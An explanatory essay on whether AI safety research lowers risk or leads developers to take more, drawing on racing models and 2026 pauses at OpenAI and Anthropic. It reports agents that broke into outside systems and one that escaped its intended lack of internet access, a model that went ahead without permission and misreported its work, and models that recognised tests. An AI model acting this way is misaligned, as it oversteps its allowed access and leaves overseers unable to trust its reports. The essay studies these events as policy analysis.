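With *L* set at 10, the model gives the results below. The last two columns also assume that capability above 1 is impossible or worth nothing to the developer.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Risk | Capability chosen, with a limit of 1 | Risk, with a limit of 1 |
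|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 1 | 9% | 1 | 9% |
| 20 | 10 | 39% | 1 | 5% |
| 40 | 30 | 53% | 1 | 2% |

In this model, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely without the limit. When *S* doubles, the developer could double *C* at the same risk, but it more than doubles *C* and accepts a higher risk. With the limit, the first safety work raises the risk because it leads to deployment, but any further safety work reduces it.

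Making aircraft safer seems to have increased crash deaths by getting more people to fly, but only up to a point. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once they were safe enough for ordinary passengers, further safety work made each flight much less dangerous, because airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly.

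The size of the effect therefore depends on how much the developer is holding back for safety. A commenter on the post saw no meaningful restraint among AI developers at the time and thought there might never be any, in which case safety work is simply good. The author largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to grow, because a future system might offer enormous benefits along with a large risk. The author took no position on the size of the effect for AI, and the exact percentages come from a formula chosen for convenience.

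### When developers are racing

Competition gives a developer another reason to use safety gains to move faster. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the results. In the model, each company trades safety against performance, and one that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if it avoids disaster. A breakthrough in alignment lets every company make its system safer without losing performance, or improve performance without adding risk. Because each company wants to beat its rivals, they may choose so much extra performance that the total risk is unchanged.

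When companies already build the most capable systems they can, however, a safety improvement always reduces the risk, because they can't use it to justify building something more capable. Small improvements in alignment may therefore achieve nothing while companies are holding back somewhat, and larger ones may start to help once companies reach the limit of what they can build. Oddly, this implies that safety research does the most good when companies care little about safety.

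The model rests on strong assumptions. It leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement also helps researchers raise the limit on performance, which would bring back some of the risk. A safety improvement can even increase the total risk, but only if it works equally well at every level of performance and the race has a particular rule for deciding the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers that very unlikely in practice, so losing part of the safety benefit is a more realistic worry than a net increase in risk.

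Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found something similar for rival countries. Making the riskiest technologies safer does less good than expected, or does harm, if the countries aren't deploying them. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms share the danger of a disaster. They race indefinitely if the danger is low, but not if it is high. Research that made the danger look low could therefore restart a race that the firms had stopped out of fear.

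All these models assume that developers pay attention to the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their place in the race. Falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. If a company cares more about its position than about the danger, lowering the danger won't change its behaviour much, so safety research keeps most of its benefit.

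Safety research is probably less likely to bring deployment forward when many companies are competing, because each is less willing to delay deployment until a safety problem is fixed. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which every firm sees enormous value in reaching AGI first. As more firms join, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety.

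### What companies held back in 2026

In 2026 leading developers held back for the first time on this scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face by the company's own agents, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules.

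| What OpenAI held back | Length of the delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra came out in September |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | At least ten days after the announcement of 18 August | The run restarted on 28 August |
| Training and most tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
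| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

Safety research both caused the August pauses and helped to end them. The agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills, so the test caused the accident as well as exposing the danger. OpenAI then kept its largest training run on hold while it ran smaller tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). The company also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the restart date.

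Sam Altman's explanation of the pause was close to the threshold model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes him saying OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He also suggested that confidence in safety would increasingly set the pace of development, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. If he meant it, anything that raises OpenAI's confidence in safety will tend to speed up its development.

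Anthropic had similar trouble when its models got into other organisations' systems during evaluations. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August. Halting the evaluations may have been sensible, but it also removed a source of evidence that can delay a dangerous release.

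The September pause began after an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences and fixed those they found. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

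Outsiders had less reason for confidence. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

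In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI didn't cite the letter as one of its two reasons in August, and the letter caused no measurable delay of its own. But a letter from a company's own staff could lower the level of risk its leaders will accept, which a better training method can't do.

### The shelved release

Alignment tests had their clearest effect on OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, and it misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in that it gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence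 against the danger that it would keep going where it shouldn't.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have been released.

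GPT-6.2 Astra wasn't clearly better aligned than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, its report on tests of the model. The new model did about as well as the old one on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. It was the first model at the "High" level for AI self-improvement that OpenAI had released outside the company.

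This looks much like risk compensation. OpenAI rejected a model that fell below its standard, and within weeks released a more capable one that scored about as well as its predecessor on safety tests. The company added stronger safeguards, so the overall risk may not have risen. But Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that safety is declining.

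OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. A customer who asks for a report and gets a false account of the work will want a different product. A company that cared only about sales would probably have accepted some of the delay, though it might instead have found the fault from complaints after the release.

### Measuring a fault and fixing it

The delays suggest that spillover from safety research can be negative. If OpenAI spends about as much as Anthropic on computing for training and research, roughly $12 billion a year, 11 days of that computing cost about $360 million. If the monitoring that led to the September pause cost $10 million and the pause set OpenAI back by the full 11 days, the spillover *k* was −36. The true figure is probably closer to zero, because OpenAI used the time to improve its defences and its rivals kept working. Still, an inexpensive evaluation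 can set a developer back by much more than the evaluation cost.

Fixing the fault brings the release forward. If OpenAI had found the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra but not known how to fix them, it would have had to wait longer, give up some of the model's persistence or lower its standard. Competition makes a very long wait unlikely. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news about GPT-6.1 came out, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. So the fixes of 2026 probably brought releases forward by weeks or months, rather than allowing the release of systems that companies would otherwise have withheld for good. A fix that removes a real danger is very likely worth having if it shortens the wait by only that much. If developers start holding systems back for years, the same fix could do much more harm by cutting the wait much shorter.

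The first example also leaves out the risk that a system poses while it is withheld from release. In 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the one that reached the chatbot were running inside OpenAI. If a system poses a 5% risk while its developer uses it internally, safety work that leads to its release at 8% risk adds three percentage points, not eight. The researcher in the example would then do harm on average only if the chance that the developer would otherwise have held back were above 80%. Work that makes internal use safer also helps even if it never affects a public release.

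Tests are less likely than fixes to cause risk compensation, because they can raise a developer's estimate of the danger. *Notes on risk compensation* mentions them as a possible way around the problem for this reason. But a test can also give a dangerous system a good score. This is more likely if developers train a model until it passes the test, since the score may improve while the fault remains. Researchers working on a fix can reduce this danger by checking it with tests not used in training and by publishing what the fix doesn't cover.

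Published tests can also bring developers' estimates of risk closer together. The commenter on the post thought a lot of technical safety work already does this, including work that isn't called evaluation. Suppose a system's real risk is 20%, and each of five developers would deploy it if they thought the risk was no more than 10%. They estimate the risk at 5%, 12%, 18%, 25% and 40%. The estimates are right on average, but the developer with the lowest one deploys the system. If shared evidence moves all five estimates to between 15% and 25%, none of the developers deploys it.
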